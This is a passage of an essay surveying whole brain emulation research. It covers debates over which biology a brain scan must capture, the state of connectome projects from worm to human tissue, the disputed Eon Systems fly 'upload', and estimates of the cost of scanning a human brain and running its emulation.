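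### Are membranes and their proteins enough?

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, has proposed a crash programme to upload human brains. He defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the discussion's host. He began with what he called the standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry:

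1. People can react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even more quickly.
2. In so short a time, chemicals can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further.
3. Any fast signal that does not cross a synapse must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals depend on differences in voltage, and in brain tissue these exist only across membranes.
5. All the information processing behind thought therefore depends on what happens in membranes and synapses.

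If this is right, an emulation can leave out gene regulation, chemical marks on DNA and the scaffolding inside cells. But davidad thinks it doesn't follow that a scan only has to capture the shapes and connections of neurons, though people often assume it does. Proteins in the neurons' membranes turn neurotransmitter signals into electrical signals, which they then shape and end. He expects at least dozens of kinds of these proteins to behave differently enough to matter, so the scan would have to measure how densely each kind covers every part of every neuron.

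The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron and that a neuron's type can be identified from its shape. davidad doubts this, because much of what people remember probably depends on the density of receptors at particular synapses, which differs even between neurons of the same type.

Electron and X-ray microscopy cannot tell so many proteins apart, so this plan needs expansion microscopy with many labels. Technicians might repeatedly wash out one set of labels and add another, or join several dyes into multicoloured tags. davidad thinks the most likely way for the expansion plan to fail is that technicians cannot label enough proteins. He also describes a lucky case in which synapse size and cell type predict the protein densities. Technicians would then need to label only samples from each brain area, and could scan the rest much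 faster with X-rays.

Step 2 has exceptions, because some chemicals spread well beyond the synapse that releases them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which neurons could detect dopamine from a single release up to 20 micrometres away, roughly a thousand times the width of a synaptic gap. The signal had a half-life of a tenth of a second, which is slow for a neuron but fast enough to affect a thought lasting a second or two.

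Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may be another gap. Another participant pointed out that they influence transmission at synapses and the speed at which signals travel along nerve fibres. davidad was about 70 per cent confident that membrane proteins would be a blocker and about 30 per cent confident that glia would be. He added that glia probably do any computing with their own membrane proteins, and that the scan would include them anyway. The roadmap also presents glia as a fairly minor problem. Modelling them in full could increase the storage needed at least tenfold, but their signals change over seconds, so they would add much less to the computation.

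The more serious problem is with step 1. A reader objected that the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may depend on changes that are slow and non-electrical. The argument works well for catching a ball or answering a simple question, but it doesn't follow that slow chemistry is irrelevant to a researcher who spends a month on a proof.

### Can anyone copy a brain without understanding it?

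In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, collected cases in which slow or unusual mechanisms do matter. One is the aversion people and animals develop to a food if they feel sick some hours after eating it. A new taste sets off two molecular processes in certain neurons. Both begin within about half an hour, and one ends after three hours and the other after eight. Data from these neurons would make no sense to somebody who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds. Some receptors also start chains of reactions inside the cell that can change almost anything about it, including which genes are active and how its synapses learn.

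His main concern is working out why a model fails. The neurons that release oxytocin during breastfeeding fire together in bursts every few minutes. Researchers took decades to build a model of individual neurons that did the same, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they wanted and the neurons were unusually easy to study. In most of the brain, nobody knows what a given circuit is supposed to do. If an emulation behaves wrongly, its builders may not know whether they measured the wrong thing, missed a chemical or made a mistake in the software.

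Byrnes would therefore reverse-engineer the brain. Once people know what the oxytocin neurons are for, they can write a program that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling, without modelling how the cells produce it. He thinks the brain has at most a few thousand such functional components, because only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and these also build the rest of the body. There may be just as many strange types of neuron and synapse to study, in which case copying the parts without understanding them would take no less effort than reverse-engineering.

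The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, takes the opposite view. He argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical features that carry signals should be well isolated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this basis. This is an argument that brains have scale separation, and Byrnes's examples show that the separation is incomplete in places. Most of his examples come from functions an emulated researcher could do without, such as milk release and food aversion. Byrnes suspects that a similar mechanism makes an idea easier to recall if you last thought about it three hours ago rather than yesterday, but he couldn't find the paper he half remembered on the subject.

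davidad's answer to the debugging problem is to practise on organoids, small cultures of human brain cells. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it is alive, then scan it and check whether the scan predicts the recording. That would expose many errors early. But an organoid has no behaviour and no known memories, so it can't show whether a scan has captured what a person has learned. Another participant worried that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data.

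The two sides agree that the first step is to map a human connectome, because both routes need one. They also agree that this would probably be the slow and expensive part.

### Why learning is the hardest part

The brain changes at several speeds. Synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after repeated use, which a model can capture with one to three extra variables per synapse. Longer-lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours. The small spines on which many synapses sit can change within hours to days, and the branches of neurons grow and retract over months. The slower changes involve more of the chemistry that the membrane argument leaves out.

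A scan reveals little about how a brain learns because it captures a single moment. It may show how strong a synapse was, but not how later experience would have changed it. Recordings of living brains rarely help, since most last only minutes or hours. Small errors in a model's spike timing may cancel out, but errors from a wrong learning rule build up, because each day's learning alters the network that does the next day's learning. Learning rules probably differ much less between people than wiring does, so researchers might be able to work them out once, in other tissue, and reuse them for each new brain.

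Zanichelli and colleagues say they offer only a glimpse of plasticity. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* criticises their report for giving no plausible plan to discover how neurons change over minutes, hours and days, and notes that the report's minimum standard for an emulation does not seem to require plasticity. In a separate guide, Schons does count the full growth and pruning of connections as part of a faithful emulation.

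A project that could not solve plasticity might still produce a frozen emulation, which reproduces moment-to-moment activity but cannot form lasting memories. davidad expects a frozen emulation from every method he knows of, and has compared the likely result to H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. A frozen emulation would be more limited than H.M., who could still improve at physical skills with practice. It could not adapt to a generic spinal cord.

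Such an emulation might keep most of one person's memories and skills, but it would lack the capacity to learn that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap requires even of a generic human emulation. It could still be useful for answering questions from what the original knew, looking for a mistake in a short proof or giving an opinion on a plan. The host of the discussion guessed that a frozen copy of a mathematics olympiad medallist, scanned at the door of the exam room, would do about as well as the original. Byrnes replied that the medallist had done most of the figuring out during the months of study beforehand. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a great deal of string theory, but Byrnes doubts it could write groundbreaking new papers, because it could not build new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

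An emulation's inability to retain new concepts is a serious limitation if Soares is right that alignment depends on people who withdraw for years and rebuild a subject's ideas. A thousandfold speed-up would not help an emulation that forgets each concept soon after learning it. According to davidad, Yudkowsky thinks emulations that cannot learn would be useless for reducing the risk from AI.

davidad is less sure. He thinks frozen emulations might be enough if "factored cognition" works, which is the idea that people can split hard intellectual work into short tasks and combine the answers. Each copy would read some notes, do one small step, write down the result and be reset. The AI agents in *Stateless Language Agents* already work in a similar way, with a shared log in place of memory.

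The method limits how much new material any one step can use. Suppose a copy can work for an hour before it loses track of what it is doing, and reads 250 words a minute. Even if it remembered everything it read, it could take in at most 15,000 words, and that would leave no time to think. It couldn't do a step that required deep familiarity with a new, book-length theory unless somebody could summarise the theory without losing what mattered. Some research can be divided into small enough steps, such as checking a long proof line by line. It is uncertain whether the search for new concepts can be, and davidad says he doesn't know.

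Builders might give the emulation an approximate learning rule, perhaps one found by machine learning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* warns that such an emulation might be just like a human over thirty seconds but slowly diverge as the inhuman learning rule changed it. A frozen copy avoids this drift because it can be reset to the person who was scanned.

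## What have connectome projects shown so far?

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists could not hope to get the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue together with the firing of all its neurons. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) cites his remark and describes an experiment that collected both kinds of data from the whole brain of a young zebrafish. That brain fills less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre, but another team has tried to do the same with a full cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

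### The main maps

All the maps in the table come from electron microscopy of thin slices of tissue.

| Tissue | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Activity recorded in the same individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions | No |
| Larval zebrafish (Fish1) | 2025 | over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million | No |
| Larval zebrafish (Fish Fire&Wire) | unfinished | about 140,000 | no final count | Yes |
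| Fruit fly, female brain | 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million | No |
| Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | over 166,000 | 125 million | No |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | Yes |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | about 150 million | No |

No project has yet finished both halves of Crick's example, the wiring map and the recording of activity. People have checked the worm and fly maps thoroughly, but nobody recorded brain activity in the animals that were mapped. The MICrONS and Fire&Wire teams recorded activity but are still correcting their maps.

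John White and colleagues spent 15 years mapping the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They traced neurons with coloured pens on printed images because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. Their map combined slices from five animals. Other groups have since mapped about ten individual worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. In both worms, mostly the same neurons touch each other, but they form synapses at different places.

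Young zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can film most of the brain at work. Fish1, the first of the two recent fish maps, comes from a seven-day-old animal. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection of the larval zebrafish brain* (2025) describes how the team also used a light microscope to find genetically labelled neurons, and so identified more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. Harvard and Google have released the map with an online tool that lets other researchers correct it.

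The second fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light during its recording session, and the same team then sliced and imaged its brain. Chen writes that researchers can now look up both the responses and the connections of most of its neurons. *Fish Fire&Wire*, the project's page at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, estimates that correcting the map will take about 35 years of proofreaders' work, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

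The largest finished connectomes are of the fruit fly. The FlyWire consortium completed a map of a female's brain in October 2024. In September 2026, after about ten years of work, Janelia, Google and other partners published a map of a male's brain and ventral nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. With two maps, researchers can begin to measure how individuals differ, which matters for emulation because a copy of a particular brain has to reproduce those differences.

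The MICrONS consortium recorded activity in part of a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue, which makes up about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Software detected 523 million synapses, and people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. The human sample that Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues described in 2024 makes up about 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. Its map is even less complete, as they had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

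### What the wiring predicts

The best evidence that a connectome reveals function comes from a model of the female fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its roughly 140,000 neurons follows the same simple rule, known as "leaky integrate-and-fire". The neuron's voltage *v* changes according to

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = −(*v* − *v*₀) + *I*,

where *I* is the input from other neurons, *v*₀ is the resting voltage and *τ* sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. If enough input arrives in a short time, *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Firing pushes the voltage of every neuron it connects to up or down. The connectome determines the size of the push, since two neurons joined by more synapses affect each other more strongly. Software that guesses each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images determines the direction.

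When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. Stimulating touch neurons on the antennae activated the pathway for grooming. The model's neurons differ only in their connections, yet according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), their firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

The model's neurons have no shape and lack the variety of ion channels found in real neurons. The model also has no hormones, does not learn, and does not represent hunger, which changes how a real fly responds to sugar. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test so that it would not interfere. The test therefore shows that wiring can predict how a signal travels from a sense organ to a muscle, which is a much easier problem than predicting what a whole active brain will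 do next.

A second fly model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, covers part of the visual system. They built a network from the wiring of 64 types of neuron and trained the unknown properties of its cells and synapses until it could detect motion. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) reports that the model's predictions agreed with neural recordings across dozens of experiments. The team could fill in the missing properties only because it knew what the circuit was for. This gives some support to Byrnes's view that copying a brain requires understanding it, although the team achieved a lot with a few general assumptions about the circuit's purpose.

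Results from fish are similar in kind. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 neurons in a zebrafish's brainstem that help hold the eyes still. Their model, based on the wiring of one fish, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others. In September 2026 a team led by Columbia University combined a connectome with other data to explain how a circuit in the elephantnose fish learns to predict sensations. Januszewski and Jain call this the most complete mechanistic account of learning in a vertebrate brain yet. It covers only one part of the hindbrain, but it suggests that connectomes can help researchers model plasticity, the hardest part of emulation.

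Predicting the activity of a whole brain has gone less well. Google researchers trained a neural network on about 1.4 hours of video of a zebrafish's brain to predict the next frames. The network did best with only a brief stretch of past activity as input, and its predictions became less reliable further into the future. It used no wiring data, and training it on two other fish first did not help. Zanichelli and colleagues caution against concluding much from a single attempt at such transfer.

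There is no mouse counterpart to Shiu's model. The Allen Institute (2026) describes one existing model, which covers about 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Such models usually get their wiring from statistical rules about which types of neuron connect, because no complete map is available.

### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, said on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

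The company's own technical account is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar under a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
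2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One pair makes the fly turn, for example, and another neuron sets its forward speed.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. The team chose a few and set by hand how strongly each affected the body. The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model supplied commands like "forward" and "left" without coordinating the legs. The video also showed lively activity in the visual system, but the team acknowledges in its post that this had little influence on the simulated fly's behavior.

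Preserving Hope, a newsletter about brain preservation, points out that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the brain model: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues made a similar point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, then trained a separate network to translate the activity of the worm's neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk on six of them must have come from the training, not from the worm's wiring.

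The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* (2026) quotes other neuroscientists on the two projects. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show its model was better. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing this by repeating the experiment with randomly connected neurons. The article says Eon used reinforcement learning to join its components, but Eon says it chose the links by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection applies either way, because the ability to walk comes from outside the connectome.

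Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, largely agreed. He told The Transmitter that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser who leads the Brain Preservation Foundation, as saying that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed criteria for success.

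Eon's system is a useful way to connect brain models to bodies, but Eon says it does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour. The system adds almost no evidence beyond what Shiu's team published in 2024.

Eon also wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a news article that calls the schedule ambitious "to put it generously". No other project expects to have even a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain by then.

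### Why the worm still has no emulation

Sceptics often ask why nobody has emulated a worm with 300 neurons, even though its wiring was mapped forty years ago. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

The main reason is that nobody has measured what most of the worm's neurons do with their inputs. Researchers can measure this by attaching a fine glass electrode to a neuron, but they have to cut the worm open and can record only one or a few cells at a time. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, covers many more, but the best recordings still capture only about half the worm's neurons, usually for minutes at a time. A crawling worm is hard to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

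The wiring diagram also misses much of the signalling. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict. Many neurons communicate by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can reach cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes neuropeptides.

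The most advanced simulation is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, including 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft virtual body with 96 muscles. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, sent signals only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm also sends them from the body to the neurons, and its worm moves towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag.

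The team checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings. It based the others on these five by grouping neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is partly a result of fitting. When the team deleted the synapses or gap junctions, the virtual worm had trouble moving forward. This shows that the model needs connections, but showing that it needs the worm's particular wiring would require a comparison with shuffled wiring.

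Another approach uses only recordings of neural activity and leaves out the biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled data from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data improved the predictions, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

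Emulation projects are also hard to organise. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, has argued that no single laboratory has all the skills and equipment an emulation needs. The available data come from many groups that collected them for other purposes. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to every other. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, and have not announced a budget or funding for it.

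The worm's history therefore shows that a wiring diagram is not enough for an emulation. It is weaker evidence about how long larger brains will take, because hardly anyone has tried to collect the missing data on the necessary scale and because the worm's nervous system is unusual in some ways. Most of its neurons respond with gradual changes in voltage, while those of fish, flies and mammals mostly fire in spikes. It also relies unusually heavily on signals that bypass synapses. Shiu's fly model captured two behaviours using only wiring and a simple rule for spiking, and nobody has managed this in the worm.

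But the worm is also easier to study than other animals. It is cheap to keep, its neurons are nearly the same in every individual, and researchers can identify almost every neuron by its colour in specially bred worms. If they cannot infer what the worm's neurons do from their structure, they have little reason to assume they can do so in a human brain, as an emulation would require.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

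In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons. According to Schons's summary of the estimate, imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

Proofreading made up more than 95 per cent of that bill because it needs so much human labour. A person can check a fly neuron in 20 to 30 minutes, but a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours. If all 70 million mouse neurons took that long, proofreading them would occupy 1.4 million people for a year. Wellcome's figures work out at $100 to $300 per neuron, so Wellcome had already assumed that most neurons would need far less time. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000,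 which would come to $70 billion for all 70 million.

In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Schons says reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. The program learned from thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Before joining two fragments, it scores whether the result would look like a real neuron, and it rejects implausible shapes. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by eighty gives about $90 million to $260 million, which is roughly what imaging costs. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging, at least for pieces of mammalian brain of about a cubic millimetre.

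A whole brain will be a harder test for tracing software than a small block of tissue, where most long nerve fibres run off the edge and the software never has to follow them to the end. Januszewski, who works on Google's tracing software, and Jain wrote in September 2026 that even a fruit fly's brain still takes years of human effort to check and annotate.

Other methods may reduce the cost further. Expansion microscopy could replace the electron microscopes, and E11 Bio's protein barcodes could reduce the proofreading. Schons thinks these methods and PATHFINDER together could make a full mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he estimates "the low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse and tens of millions for further ones, assuming proofreading becomes almost entirely automatic. The higher estimate seems safer, since nobody has yet combined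 the new methods at this scale.

The cost per neuron has also fallen steeply over the longer term, from about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. It would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse connectome to cost less than a billion dollars.

No project has yet set out to image and trace an entire mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a programme to map about a thirtieth of one by 2028, and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Storage is an obstacle because the images of one mouse brain would fill between half a billion and a billion gigabytes, though compression could reduce this greatly.

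### Are small brains within reach?

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain emulation more than hardware or algorithms do. A gaming computer can already run a simple model of every neuron in a fly, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's nervous system at single-cell resolution. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, just over one per cent of the brain, and most of these methods are too slow to detect individual spikes. Recordings also cover little of an animal's life, since one that lasts hours counts as long and even a worm lives for two weeks.

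The short summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could be emulated within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years, on a budget of about $100 million. The Allen Institute gives the same range, but not independently, because one of its scientists, Anton Arkhipov, helped write the report. Schons says he based his forecast on conversations with dozens of experts and on guesses from technological trends.

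Other specialists are less optimistic. According to Preserving Hope, much of the fly neuroscience community thought before Eon's announcement that uploading a fly was decades away. They disagree partly about what counts as success. Preserving Hope's standard is an emulation of a particular fly that can do everything the original could, in any situation and for as long as the model runs. The web edition of the report, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a much lower minimum, requiring nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types, and neurons that work at the speed of real spikes. The neurons can be as simple as those in Shiu's 2024 model, which already comes close to meeting this standard, although the report notes that a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

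Schons himself asks for more biological detail, including hormones and changes in wiring. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals. Emulating a generic fly could show which biological details matter, but not that anyone can copy what a particular fly has learned.

The estimates also come from people with a stake in the field. The report discloses that Shiu, one of its co-authors, owns shares in Eon. None of this makes the forecast wrong, and the fly and zebrafish projects have so far delivered maps that seemed out of reach twenty years ago. But mapping a brain is very different from emulating it, as work on the worm shows, and the forecast depends on somebody paying for large amounts of new data. According to the summary, everyone in the world who works specifically on brain emulation could fit into one workshop room.

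With the Fire&Wire zebrafish, researchers can for the first time test the crucial step of predicting neural activity in a whole vertebrate brain from its wiring. They can build a model from the fish's wiring alone, predict how its neurons respond to a moving pattern or a flash of light, and compare the predictions with recordings of the same neurons. If the predictions are accurate, they will strengthen the case for inferring activity in brains too large to record. Janelia gives other laboratories early access to the data, provided they submit no papers based on it before December 2027.

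## When could human emulations run, how fast and at what cost?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. Forecasts for emulating a human brain range from before 2040 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different achievements.

Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and they assume that somebody first emulates a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He adds that the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. It would be generic, like the first animal emulations he expects, so it would not have any alignment researcher's memories or skills.

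Anders Sandberg's median forecast for when whole brain emulation will first exist is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. davidad is more optimistic, and he has a particular person in mind. He described his own proposal as the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding", though he expects them to be frozen emulations.

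*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by LessWrong forum user djbinder, compares forecasts for human emulation with forecasts for AI. djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Expert forecasts for human emulation start in the mid-2040s, and djbinder thinks they mostly describe a model that behaves like a brain for a few seconds. Schons might object that such a model isn't a real emulation, since he thinks a real one must include changes in wiring. djbinder concludes that emulation is very unlikely to come before AGI, which is also the usual view among researchers.

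The memo gives the most detailed public estimate of what an emulated researcher would cost to run. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the calculations and wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic. The numbers therefore need checking against the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, from which djbinder took many of them.

### What would it cost to scan a human brain?

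In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad estimated the cost of scanning one brain with light-sheet microscopes, which light up a thin layer of tissue at a time:

1. The brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them 11 times in each direction multiplies this by 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres per second, so it would need 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, or about six million years.
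3. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

This leaves out research and running costs. The discussion's host estimated that the whole project would cost about $500 billion over 15 years. With one microscope per square metre, the laboratory floor would measure about 780 metres on each side.

Mass production would reduce the price of the microscopes. Another participant pointed out that if the price falls by 20 per cent each time total production doubles, the last microscopes would cost only 1.4 per cent as much as the first. But that calculation starts from a single microscope, and manufacturers have already sold many at around $200,000, so the current price may already reflect much of the saving.

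The cheaper version of the plan uses a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that sends intense X-rays down beamlines to separate experiments. It works only in davidad's lucky case, where the shapes of cells and synapses predict the density of each receptor. The tissue would still need expanding, since davidad assumes X-ray voxels about 300 nanometres wide. At the current speed of ten minutes per cubic millimetre, one beamline would take about 36,000 years to scan the expanded brain. He assumes engineers can make this ten times faster and rounds the result to 3,000 years. Three hundred beamlines at $10 million each could then finish in ten years for $3 billion. Without the tenfold improvement, finishing in ten years would cost more than $30 billion.

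Estimates for X-ray scanning vary widely. Logan Collins, a researcher, has suggested that a synchrotron could scan a human brain in about one year. davidad thinks this estimate relies on too many improvements working together and on voxels too coarse to measure synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers already compete heavily for beamline time, and that detectors must improve a great deal before X-rays could scan whole mammalian brains.

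Light microscopy has advanced since davidad made his estimate. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used an ordinary laboratory microscope and a method called LICONN to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. djbinder calculates that at this rate a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, roughly a seventh of davidad's total. Existing optics 56 times faster would reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years, but nobody has yet made them work at the resolution needed to trace synapses.

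| Method | Machine-years | Equipment cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet (davidad) | 6 million | $120 billion | The price per microscope stays at $200,000 |
| X-ray (davidad) | 3,000 | $3 billion | Imaging becomes ten times faster, and shape predicts receptor density |
| Electron microscopy (djbinder) | 190,000 | about $100 billion | Shape alone is enough |
| Light-sheet with faster optics (djbinder) | 16,000 | about $4 billion | The fast optics reach the resolution of LICONN |

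The electron microscopy estimate scales up from a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that twenty microscopes would take about four years to scan one, but nobody has done it. The memo mistakenly says the microscopes "took" that long, which doesn't affect the arithmetic but makes the method sound better tested than it is.

The $4 billion also covers only one round of imaging. djbinder says a microscope can distinguish four to six kinds of labelled protein in each round, but davidad thinks dozens of kinds matter. Imaging thirty kinds, at five per round, would take six rounds and cost about $24 billion.

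Software would then have to do nearly all the proofreading. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the human sample that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Images of the whole brain would fill at least two zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. However, Zanichelli and colleagues cite compression methods that shrink such data 128-fold.

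Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome at current equipment prices by a thousand to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. That is more than the tens of billions he forecasts for the entire first emulation, so his forecast depends on equipment becoming much cheaper.

Nobody has funded a project on this scale. By the 2023 discussion, davidad was working for ARIA, a British government research agency, on what he called "a completely different plan" with a smaller budget. When the host asked what he would do for uploading with $1 billion, he said he would begin with experiments on labelling membrane proteins, a beamline dedicated to brains, robotic assembly lines for microscopes and finishing the emulation of the worm.

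### What hardware would one emulation need?

The 2008 roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human emulation range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on how much detail the model includes. djbinder uses the more detailed of the 2025 report's two cases, in which each neuron has five electrically distinct compartments and each synapse briefly weakens or strengthens with use. The program updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second.

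| | Number | Operations per second for each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind a brain model uses, so the computation alone would need about 200,000 of them. The 2025 report suggested that Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, was roughly powerful enough. But djbinder points out that this estimate relied on the chips' much higher speed at the dense matrix multiplication used in AI models, which is of little use for simulating a sparse network of neurons.

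Most synapse updates are unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times per second, so in almost every step no spike reaches a given synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues think that updating a synapse only when a spike arrives could reduce the computation a hundredfold or more. djbinder allows for only a 10- to 50-fold gain, because graphics chips handle scattered updates poorly and have to send spikes to one another.

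Memory then becomes the main constraint, since the chips have to store the state of every synapse even while it is idle. djbinder adds long-term plasticity, which both cases in the 2025 report leave out, and estimates that this doubles the memory per synapse. With numbers stored at lower precision, the total comes to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would fill about 44,000 H100s.

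djbinder's overall range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as the central estimate. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The memo's main text mentions deleting weak synapses as a possible further saving, but the appendix already relies on it to get down to 20,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning. Without it, the cost is about $80,000 an hour.

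The true figure could be much higher or lower. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that their more detailed case is not an upper limit. It leaves out glia and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits, and a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. djbinder's allowance for plasticity is also an estimate for a program that nobody yet knows how to write. On the other hand, newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 could store the two petabytes in djbinder's central case. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons.

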